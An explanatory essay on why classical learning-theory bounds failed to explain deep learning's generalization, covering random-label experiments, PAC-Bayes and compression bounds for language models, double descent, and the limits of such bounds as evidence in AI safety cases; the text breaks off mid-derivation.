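# What learning theory's failures to predict deep learning mean for AI safety guarantees

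## What learning theory promises and what a safety guarantee claims

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a system trained on examples will perform well on new ones. It began with simple systems, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says it fully guaranteed that training them would succeed and that the results would hold up on new data. Today's prominent AI systems are built on deep learning, which trains large neural networks. These networks generalize better than the classical results can guarantee or explain, and engineers still train them with methods they found largely by trial and error.

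The mismatch matters for AI safety because developers and regulators would like stronger grounds for trusting a powerful AI system than good test results, and a theorem seems to offer the strongest. Whether it does depends on what the theorem assumes and exactly what it concludes.

### Learning from examples

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, a training program runs the network on an example with a known correct answer, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next example, often millions of times.

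The training error is the share of the training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Users care more about the true error, which is the share of all possible new examples from the same source that the network would get wrong. No one can observe the true error, because no one has all those examples, so practitioners estimate it by measuring the test error on examples kept out of training. The generalization gap is the difference between the training error and the true error.

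Training error is usually lower than error on new data because the prediction rule was selected for doing well on the training data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each, where the archers stand for candidate prediction rules and the trial shots for the training data. A bull's-eye is decent evidence of skill in a small group, but in a huge crowd of poor archers somebody will hit the bull's-eye by luck, get picked, and then shoot badly in the competition.

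Seldin also gives an extreme case in which a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n of them, and it may choose any table that assigns "even" or "odd" to every ID. Some table fits every observed student, so the training error is zero. But at least half the students remain unseen, and on those the table can do no better than a coin flip, so the expected true error is at least one quarter.

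Test data protect against this only until they are used to choose a model. Seldin warns that calling some data a test set does not make it one. If a team checks a model on the test set, dislikes the result and tries another kind of model, it has begun to select models by their test results.

The mathematics requires that examples be drawn independently, so that one carries no information about the next, and that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Seldin stresses that the results are not valid unless both conditions hold. He gives the example of a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. Both are in English, but the model's accuracy can change dramatically. Such a difference between training inputs and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift, and it affects most deployed systems to some degree.

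### The finite-class bound, worked twice

Suppose first that there is a single rule, and that somebody fixed it before seeing any data. Testing it on n examples is like flipping a biased coin n times to learn the bias. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the observed share of errors is likely to stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a risk of failure that the analyst picks in advance,

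true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The probability is over random draws of the sample. With δ = 0.01, at most about one sample in a hundred would make the rule look better than it is by more than the square-root term.

A learner, though, picks its rule after seeing the data. The remedy is to require that the sample mislead about none of the candidates. Let |H| be the number of functions the model could represent. Split the permitted risk equally, so that each function gets δ/|H|, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one separately. The chance that the sample misleads about at least one of them is no more than the sum of these small risks, which is δ. The finite-class bound follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

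true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound holds for every function in the class at once, including whichever one training selects. It is a basic generalization bound, a theorem that, with stated probability, error on new data is at most training error plus a computable term. That term grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends only on the logarithm of |H|. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles ln|H|. Leaving ln|H| out is still a mistake. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies the single-rule formula to trained classifiers only as a diagnostic for comparison, and cautions that it is not automatically a guarantee when the same data both fitted and tested the classifier.

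Suppose the class has 1,000 rules, there are 50,000 examples, and δ = 0.01. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, and the logarithm of 1/δ, which is 100, is about 4.6. Their sum, 11.5, divided by twice the number of examples is 0.000115, and the square root of that is about 0.011. If the chosen rule errs on 5% of the training examples, then with 99% probability its true error is at most about 6.1%, which is a tight enough bound to be useful.

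A neural network with one million 32-bit parameters is tiny by current standards, but its parameters have 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible settings. |H| can be as large as that, in which case its natural logarithm is about 22.2 million and the ln(1/δ) term is negligible. With the same 50,000 examples, dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives about 15, so the theorem guarantees that the error rate is at most the training error plus roughly 1,500 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. More data would eventually make it informative, but the extra term drops below 1 only at about 11 million examples, and reducing it to ten percentage points takes about 1.1 billion.

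The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, extends the same idea to infinite classes. It is the size of the largest set of examples that a class can label in every possible way. When it is finite, a similar bound holds, with a term that grows with the VC dimension in place of ln|H|.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) shows that the VC dimension of simple networks with p parameters is at most on the order of p log p, and concludes that the resulting generalization bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. Many networks in practical use have far more parameters than examples, so the bound is uninformative for them.

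### Guarantees, estimates and safety cases

A guarantee is a conclusion that follows by proof from stated assumptions. The conclusion can be about a probability, so the finite-class bound is a guarantee even though it allows failure with probability δ. An estimate is a measured or fitted number, such as a test error of 2%, and it can be very good. Hoeffding's inequality turns one kind of estimate into a guarantee, but that guarantee applies only if the independence and same-source assumptions are true.

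A safety case sets out evidence about a system and argues from it, step by step, that people can safely use the system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, takes its definition from Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The evidence may include test results, analysis, historical records and expert judgement.

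The practice grew out of industrial accidents. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which wrote safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957 and was legally required to from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade of their introduction, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the safety cases caused.

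Early safety cases were narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers assessing an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers found no good way to fit a computer system into the narrative. So they required an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. Safety cases have consisted of a claim, evidence and an argument ever since.

AI developers and governments took up the idea in earnest from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that a safety case for the most capable models have four components: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects mathematical arguments to be one kind of evidence, alongside experiments, failed attempts by expert attackers to break a safeguard, and facts about the company and the setting.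 In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those that existed then.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists from older industries, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model at release, whereas established practice builds the case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of how engineers designed and built it, not only because its test flights ended without a crash. Learning theory could have a role here, because a theorem about training is evidence of how a system came to be the way it is, and Feakins and colleagues find too little of that evidence in AI safety cases.

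A small invented example shows how a theorem can enter. A company screens the requests that reach its chatbot, and its safety case needs the claim that the filter misses at most 3% of dangerous requests. Staff draw 10,000 dangerous requests at random from last year's records, run the filter on them, and find that it misses 100, or 1%. With δ = 0.01, the single-rule bound adds about 1.5 percentage points. The miss rate is therefore at most about 2.5%, provided that all of the following hold:

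- The bound is correct. A proof establishes this.
- Staff labelled and counted the requests correctly.
- Nobody used these 10,000 requests to build or tune the filter.
- The requests were independent draws, and next year's dangerous requests will come from the same source as last year's.

Only the first item is mathematics. The last is the weakest, because people who want dangerous answers will reword their requests until one gets through, and last year's records do not include these new wordings. The company must also argue that a 3% miss rate is safe enough, which depends on what the missed requests could lead to.

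Rushby distinguishes deductive steps in an argument, where the premises prove the conclusion, from inductive steps, where they only strongly support it. In the example, the theorem supplies a deductive step, but the safety claim also depends on premises about people and the future, which can only have inductive support. So a safety case that contains a theorem is still not a proof of safety, and assessors have no agreed way to measure how strong the inductive support is.

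### How a theory can fall short

People who complain that learning theory failed to predict deep learning may have quite different complaints in mind.

The theory may have been uninformative. For the million-parameter network, the theorem and the arithmetic are correct, but readers learn nothing about the network's true error from the result. The 1,500% is an upper limit, not a prediction that the network will do badly. Zhao concludes that VC theory is correct but often too coarse for deep learning. It counts every pattern of labels that a network could produce, and large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. It does not account for the structure of real data or for which solution training tends to find.

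Or the theory may have led people to a false prediction. A proved theorem stays true whatever experiments show, but its assumptions can fail in a particular case, and people often infer more than it implies. For example, someone might notice that the extra term grows with |H| and conclude that bigger networks must do worse on new data. The bound doesn't imply this, and an experiment can refute it.

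The theory may also address a different question from the one a safety claim depends on. The bounds above concern average error on new examples from the same source. They do not cover distribution shift, as Zhao notes, or adversarial robustness, which is how well a model handles inputs designed to make it fail. Safety claims often concern these two problems. A developer may need a worst-case claim about the most harmful input, but the bounds support only an average-case claim.

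For a safety case, a theorem that answers a different question is probably the most dangerous of these failures. An error bound of 1,500% is obviously not reassuring, and experiments can catch a false prediction, but checking a sound theorem's proof won't reveal that the theorem is about the wrong quantity. In the filter example, the bound could be correct even if the company's customers were no safer.

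Learning theorists did not foresee several central facts about deep networks: very large ones generalize, test error can fall a second time as models grow, and some abilities appear abruptly with scale. In each case, was the theory uninformative, wrong, or about something else? The answer bears on which safety guarantees depend on this kind of theory and how much confidence a safety case can draw from them.

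## Large networks that generalize when classical bounds say nothing

### The random-label experiment

For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the finite-class bound allows an error rate of 1,500%. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed with a simple experiment that a sharper count of what the network can fit cannot lower that figure enough to make the bound useful. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Then they trained the same networks on the same photographs with random labels, so that a frog might be labeled a truck.

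With random labels, a photograph carries no information about its label, so nothing a network learns from the training set can help it label new photographs. The networks fitted the random labels almost as easily as the true ones, with the same settings, although the researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot. The figures below are for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the photographs, two common forms of regularization. Regularization refers to precautions against overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

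| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

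The networks trained on random labels classified 10% of new pictures correctly, the same rate as guessing among ten categories. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any adjustment of its settings for the task. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports similar results for most, if not all, overparameterized architectures, those with more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly.

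Regularization does not explain the difference between the two runs. It raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalized well without it. Even with regularization, the ImageNet network fitted about 90% of the random labels.

The experiment rules out explanations based on theorems that bound the generalization gap using only the number of examples and what the network could fit.

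1. Both runs use the same network and the same number of examples, so the term has the same value in both.
2. With random labels the training error is 0% and the true error is 90%. If the theorem is true, the term must be at least 90 percentage points, leaving aside the small permitted risk δ.
3. With true labels the term is therefore also at least 90 points, and the theorem cannot rule out that the network is guessing. The small Inception network's measured error was about 14%.

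This argument rules out the VC dimension as an explanation for why these networks generalize. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, a standard alternative that measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model. Uniform stability depends only on the training algorithm, so it is the same whether the labels are true or random.

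*Patterns, predictions, and actions* also concludes that proving convergence may give no information about generalization, because training converged just as well on random labels.

Theorists knew long before 2016 that counting parameters was not enough, but they had no replacement that worked on the networks people were training. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, looking back on papers he had refereed for a neural-network conference, asked why networks with so many parameters do not overfit. Three years later Peter Bartlett proved a bound that depended on the size of a network's parameters rather than their number, though Zhang and colleagues note that it does not carry over to the type of network now in common use.

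### Counting only the networks that training reaches

The finite-class and VC bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that, on nearly every sample, the measured error is close to the true error for all functions in the class at once. Zhang and colleagues' result does not rule out applying this approach to a smaller class. Training on real data never produces most of the functions a network could represent, so a theorem might not need to cover them. Many theorists tried this, usually by limiting the class to networks whose parameters are small or stay close to their random starting values.

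Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how generalization bounds change with more training data. They trained five-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits, updating the parameters after every example. As the training set grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.43, while the bounds rose with an exponent of at least 0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third but makes the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds grow because they penalize the parameters' distance from their starting point, which increases when there is more data to fit. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

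To test whether a better measure of distance might fix this, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which no restriction of the function class can help, even one that keeps only the functions training produces, all of which have tiny test errors.

In their simplest case, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and a very large number that contain only noise. Training produces a classifier with a correct part, learned from the informative coordinates, and a second part learned from the noise in the training examples. The second part has almost no effect on how the classifier labels a new input, because that input's noise is unrelated to the noise in the training examples. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set produces a set that is exactly as probable a sample as the original, and the same classifier gets every example in it wrong.

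Every classifier that training can produce has a bad sample of this kind. Under uniform convergence, the analyst can discard a fraction δ of all possible samples, but must discard the same samples for every classifier, and δ is too small to remove all the bad ones. Some classifier therefore remains together with its bad sample, on which its measured error is 100% although its true error is close to zero. The bound must be at least as large as that difference, so it is nearly vacuous.

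Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in a trained neural network. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a wide network to tell which sphere a point came from. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which lets the networks generalize, but that have tiny irregularities around the training data.

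The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which also rule out a measured error much higher than the true error. A safety guarantee requires only a limit on how far the true error can exceed the measured error. Existing proof techniques are effectively two-sided, though, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that this includes the PAC-Bayes bounds described below, in the settings they studied. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization. They also point out that deleting the noisy residue from their linear classifier gives a new classifier with a good bound. That bound does not explain why the original generalizes, but it suggests changing a network until a useful bound can be proved for it. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also considers a less drastic diagnosis, that networks are unusually confident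 around their training examples in a way that makes the bounds misleading, and finds no strong evidence for it.

### Testing the proposed measures

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if it ranked networks correctly, giving smaller values to those that generalize better.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this on a large scale. They chose seven features of training, including depth, width and learning rate, gave each three possible values, and trained networks with all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks. They aimed to stop every network at the same training loss, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped predict the generalization gap. They then ranked the networks by each of more than 40 measures and compared each ranking with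 the ranking by actual generalization gap. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

The VC dimension scored −0.25, mainly because deeper networks have a higher VC dimension but had smaller generalization gaps. A prominent bound based on the norms of the network's layers did worse, at −0.54. Choosing a network at random would have worked better than using either measure. Sharpness, which reflects how far one can disturb the parameters before the training error rises noticeably, gave the best results, with one version scoring 0.48.

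Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory of generalization should work in all the conditions it claims to cover, and that an average can hide complete failure in some of them. They tested how well 24 measures predicted which of two experiments had the larger generalization gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs, and scored each measure by its worst setting. By that score, no measure did better than a coin flip, and each was wrong every time for at least one kind of change between the experiments.

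Most measures remained reliable when the amount of training data changed, which suggests that the perverse growth Nagarajan and Kolter found depends on the training method. When width or depth changed, every measure failed in some settings, although some based on PAC-Bayes worked in a large share of settings. This is a problem for AI safety because developers want to know what happens when they build a bigger model.

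Both studies used small image classifiers, so their scores may not apply to language models. But a safety case concerns one particular system, so the stricter test is the relevant one. A measure that works on average gives little assurance about a new system if nobody can predict where the measure will fail.

### Charging for the function that training chose

A more successful approach changes what the bound counts. The finite-class bound divides the permitted risk δ equally among all |H| functions, but nothing in the proof requires equal shares. Before seeing any data, the analyst can give each function h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allot it the share δ × P(h). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each function with its own share gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

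true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If every weight is 1/|H|, this bound reduces to the finite-class bound. With unequal weights, the extra term depends on which function training produced. The size of the class no longer matters, and the class may be infinite, provided one can list its members. The bound still holds if the weights are poorly chosen, but it will be loose.

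One natural choice favours functions with short descriptions. With a file format fixed in advance, a network whose file is L bits long gets the weight 2 to the power −L. If no valid file is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) equals L × ln 2, or about 0.69 L. Ordinary files lack this property, and adding 2 ln L corrects for that. To get a short file, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) first rounds the parameters to a small set of values (quantization), then applies a general-purpose compressor of the kind used for web pages.

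The earlier example was a network with a million 32-bit parameters, which occupy 4 megabytes, and 50,000 training examples. If the network is compressed to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) and then errs on 5% of the training examples, L × ln 2 is about 5,545, the correction 2 ln L adds 18, and with δ = 0.01 the last term adds 4.6. Dividing the sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.236. Adding this to the training error shows that, with 99% probability, the true error is at most about 29%, compared with the finite-class bound of 1,500%. With ten times as many examples, the added term would fall from 23.6 percentage points to 7.5.

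With 50,000 examples, the extra term drops below 100 percentage points only when the compressed file is smaller than about 18 kilobytes, less than half a percent of the original size. The bound also applies to the compressed network, whose training error may be higher than the original's.

Unlike the VC dimension, this kind of bound can distinguish a network that, has memorized random labels from one that has learned a real regularity. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels, each with ten possible values, must contain those labels in some form, and no file format chosen in advance can reliably store them in fewer than about 166,000 bits. Putting that length into the formula gives an extra term of about 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous for the memorizing network, as it should be. A network that has learned a real regularity can have a much shorter file.

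PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to probability distributions over functions. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a term that grows with the distance between a distribution fixed before training and one chosen afterwards. If many nearby parameter settings work equally well, the chosen distribution can cover them all, which makes this term smaller than it would be if one setting had to be specified exactly. People often use the name "PAC-Bayes" for the whole family of bounds, including the file-size version.

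### From handwritten digits to language models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound on the error in classifying handwritten digits for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The bound applied to a randomized network, with noise in its parameters, that they had adjusted to make the bound small. Two years later Jiang and colleagues still described almost all existing bounds as vacuous on current tasks.

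Language models added two difficulties. The first is that they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and their performance is usually measured by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. This loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one, so researchers mix a little random guessing into the model's predictions, which they call smoothing. The second is that neighbouring tokens are not independent, so Sanae Lotfi and colleagues at first treated whole documents as the examples. But a modern model may have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the necessary compression, by a factor of more than 100, severely damages the model's performance.

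Lotfi and colleagues then switched to individual tokens, which are far more numerous. Finzi and colleagues tightened that approach by accounting for how much the loss varies, and applied it to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their theorem covers a smoothed and quantized version of each model. In their typical example, the loss on the training text is about 2 units and the theorem adds at most 1.8, while random guessing would give about 11. This means the original model typically gives the right token a chance of about 1 in 7. The theorem guarantees roughly 1 in 45 for the altered model, which is far better than the 1 in 50,000 from guessing.

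In the theorem, the preceding text stays fixed as it was in training, and only each next token is drawn again. The quantity therefore describes other possible continuations of the training text and applies only indirectly to documents the model has never seen.

Even a heavily quantized file grows with the number of parameters, whatever the model has learned. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) record the training process instead. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which ones the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting state and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly. When the two models make similar predictions, each selection takes few bits to record. For models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data, the code takes only about one bit per parameter. Using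 this code in the theorem of Finzi and colleagues gives the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters. The bounds cover the student's per-token loss, not the teacher's.

Users care more about right answers than about next-token loss. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, after further training on problems with checkable answers. Their bound takes the original model as given and penalizes only the change made by further training. To keep that change small, they train a teacher without restriction, train a student to imitate it with only a tiny adjustment to the student's parameters, and then quantize the adjustment. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and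 database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. For the mathematics set of 456,285 problems, the main penalty is 7 or 8 points, which by the formula corresponds to an adjustment of about one kilobyte. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model gave vacuous bounds.

Zhu and colleagues used theory to design training that would produce a network with a guarantee, rather than to explain a network that already existed. They accepted some loss of performance in return. A developer who deploys the student network has a bound on that network itself, not on a simplified version of it.

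Other recent bounds cover narrower cases. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers a small classifier trained on top of a language model to detect hateful tweets. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) prove a bound for the architecture behind today's language models, but only for text generated by a mathematical model that they invented for the purpose and do not consider a realistic text generator.

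Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, measure complexity by the number of distinct internal features a model uses. They bound the smoothed next-token loss at 13.60 bits for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing, and at 14.84 bits for the much smaller GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62. They compute both bounds from 70,000 held-out text sequences, and they concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to such data would give a tighter result. For GPT-2 Small, their method adds about 7.5 bits to the measured loss, while Hoeffding's inequality would add less than a tenth of a bit. They defend their bound as an explanation of why the model generalizes. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly is better for a developer who has fresh data and only needs a trustworthy number.

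### Did the older theory already cover this?

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these successes undermine the usual claim that theory failed. The weighted bound goes back to work from 1984, and PAC-Bayes to the late 1990s. He writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He thinks theorists and textbooks focused on the size of the hypothesis class when they should have asked which of its members are likely.

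Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is a learning method's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A hard bias forbids the disfavoured solutions, while a soft one permits them but makes the method choose them only when they are needed to fit the data. For fitting a curve to a handful of points, the traditional advice is to use a formula with few terms, because one with many terms can wiggle through every point. Wilson uses many terms but penalizes the higher ones more heavily. The fitted curve is then a line if the points lie on a line, and it uses the higher terms if the points follow a more intricate pattern. In his tests, a 15-term curve of this type matched or beat both a simple curve and an unpenalized 15-term curve, whatever the amount of data.

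He also shows that the random-label result holds for models other than neural networks. A curve with 150 terms and the same sort of penalty fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the result on CIFAR-10 itself. He argues that double descent, in which test error falls a second time as models grow, also occurs outside neural networks.

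His mathematical argument is persuasive. The random-label experiment showed that the best-known bounds were uninformative for large networks, but it did not refute learning theory. It did refute the inference many people had drawn from those bounds, that a model able to memorize its data will do badly on new data. The weighted bound never supported that inference.

Whether the theory could have forecast the success of large networks is a separate question. Wilson's recipe for computing a bound is to train a model, measure its training error and file size, and put both numbers into the formula, so it requires a finished model. To predict the outcome beforehand, one would need to know that training will find a function with a short description, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem shows that compressible networks generalize, but the fact that large networks trained on real data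 are compressible was discovered empirically. The first non-vacuous bounds came after practitioners had already found that such networks work.

The recent bounds come closer to prediction. For a fixed amount of data, Qiu and colleagues' bound improves as models grow, and so does the real test loss. When they train a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound is best after about one pass and then worsens as the model gradually overfits. But they calculate the bound from finished runs in both cases. They do make a forecast by extrapolation: if the present trend in compressibility continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow together. Finzi and colleagues had projected the same a year earlier from a rougher estimate of model complexity, and the rigorous calculation agreed. But the trend is a fitted curve and could break. Qiu and colleagues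 leave the use of such bounds to decide how to train a model for future work. Some other theories do predict results before training, using methods that have little to do with bounds.

### Rare harms and changed inputs

Even the tightest of these results bounds only an average. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations. That failure changes its average accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point, while the slack in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues is at least six percentage points. More data would reduce the slack, but accuracy on mathematics problems would still not measure harm. Next-token loss is even less suitable for a safety case, because ordinary text includes instructions for dangerous things, and a model that predicts those instructions well has a lower loss.

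The bounds also assume that inputs in use come from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the kind of problem changes, unless someone has labelled examples of the new kind. With such examples they can prove a bound for the new problems, but its formula has no term for the model's complexity, only the Hoeffding term. The guarantee therefore comes from testing the model on the new inputs and no longer depends on how compressible the model is.

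Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose monitoring a running model for changed inputs, because unfamiliar text activates an unusual number of internal features. When they fed Gemma-2B random tokens, their bound rose from 13.60 bits to 27.17. But random tokens are easy to recognize as strange, and someone trying to extract dangerous help will write something that looks normal. Average error is a poor guide to how a model handles inputs that somebody has chosen. The network trained on two spheres had a small and falling error on random test points, yet it got tens of thousands of points wrong that were a tenth of a unit away from examples it had learned correctly.

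## Test error that falls, rises and falls again

### The U-shaped curve

Besides the generalization bounds, statisticians had another reason to expect large models to do badly on new data. Suppose a researcher could draw many training sets from the same source and train a model on each. Bias is how far the average of the models' predictions lies from the right answer, and variance is how widely the predictions scatter around that average. For squared error, the expected error on a new example is exactly

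bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part of the answer that no model could predict.

A straight line fitted to points along a curve has high bias because it can't follow the curve, but it has low variance because it changes little from one sample to the next. A formula with many terms can follow the curve, but it also fits the noise in each sample, so its variance is high. As a model gains parameters, bias should fall and variance rise, so test error should first fall and then rise, in a U shape.

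Generations of students learned to look for the level of model complexity at the bottom of the U-shaped test error curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites the lesson a standard textbook drew from this curve, that a model that makes no errors on its training data has overfitted and will probably do badly on new examples.

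### Double descent

By then, practitioners were routinely training networks to zero training error and getting good predictions. Belkin and colleagues extended the curve past the point where the textbook version ended. They trained random Fourier features models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. These models are simple relatives of neural networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training sets only the N weights on its outputs. The researchers varied N, and when many settings of the weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

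As N increased toward 10,000, test error fell and then rose, tracing the usual U. It peaked at N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the model had just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. There the model was useless for recognizing digits. Beyond the threshold the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. They also found it in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in a neural network with one hidden layer. The network had to fit ten outputs for each of 4,000 images, so its threshold was at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

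They attribute the second fall to the preference for small weights. A larger model can fit the same data in more ways, including smoother ones. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the solution with 40 features had a norm (a measure of the overall size of its weights) of about 695, while the solution with 4,000 features had one of about 159 and looked much smoother.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and trained each version for up to 4,000 passes through the data. They often mislabeled some of the training images on purpose, which made the peak in test error larger.

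| Network and task | Wrong labels added | Peak in test error as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | None | No, only a plateau |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5% to 20% | Yes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | None | Yes |
| Five-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | None | Yes with one standard training method (Adam), no with another (SGD) |
| Five-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 10% to 20% | Yes |
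| Transformers, translation | None | Yes |

Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during the training of a single large network, though in the experiments this happened only when wrong labels were added. For medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data, test error fell and then rose during training, so it was best to stop early.

Most surprisingly, some translation models of intermediate size got worse at predicting new text when Nakkiran and colleagues trained them on 18,000 German–English examples instead of 4,000. More data lowers the whole error curve, but fitting it exactly takes a larger model, so the peak moves towards larger models and a model that is well past the peak with 4,000 examples can be at the peak with 18,000.

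To cover all three cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples used.

### Deriving the peak

Linear regression has the same peak, and there it can be calculated. Each example has p features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Such features are called isotropic because no direction among them is special. The value to predict is y = x·β + ε, where x is the list of features, β is the list of p true coefficients, and ε is noise with variance σ². From n examples, the learner picks the coefficients with the smallest squared training error. If many fit equally well, it picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches the same solution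 when it starts from zero.

With these features, the expected squared error on a new example, excluding the unavoidable σ², is the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients. Let X be the n × p table of features.

When there are fewer parameters than examples:

1. The fitted coefficients differ from β by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. This averages to zero, so there is no bias.
2. Averaged over the noise, the squared length of this difference is σ² times the sum of the p diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹.
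3. For Gaussian features, each of these entries averages 1/(n−p−1). The variance is therefore σ²p/(n−p−1).

When there are more parameters than examples:

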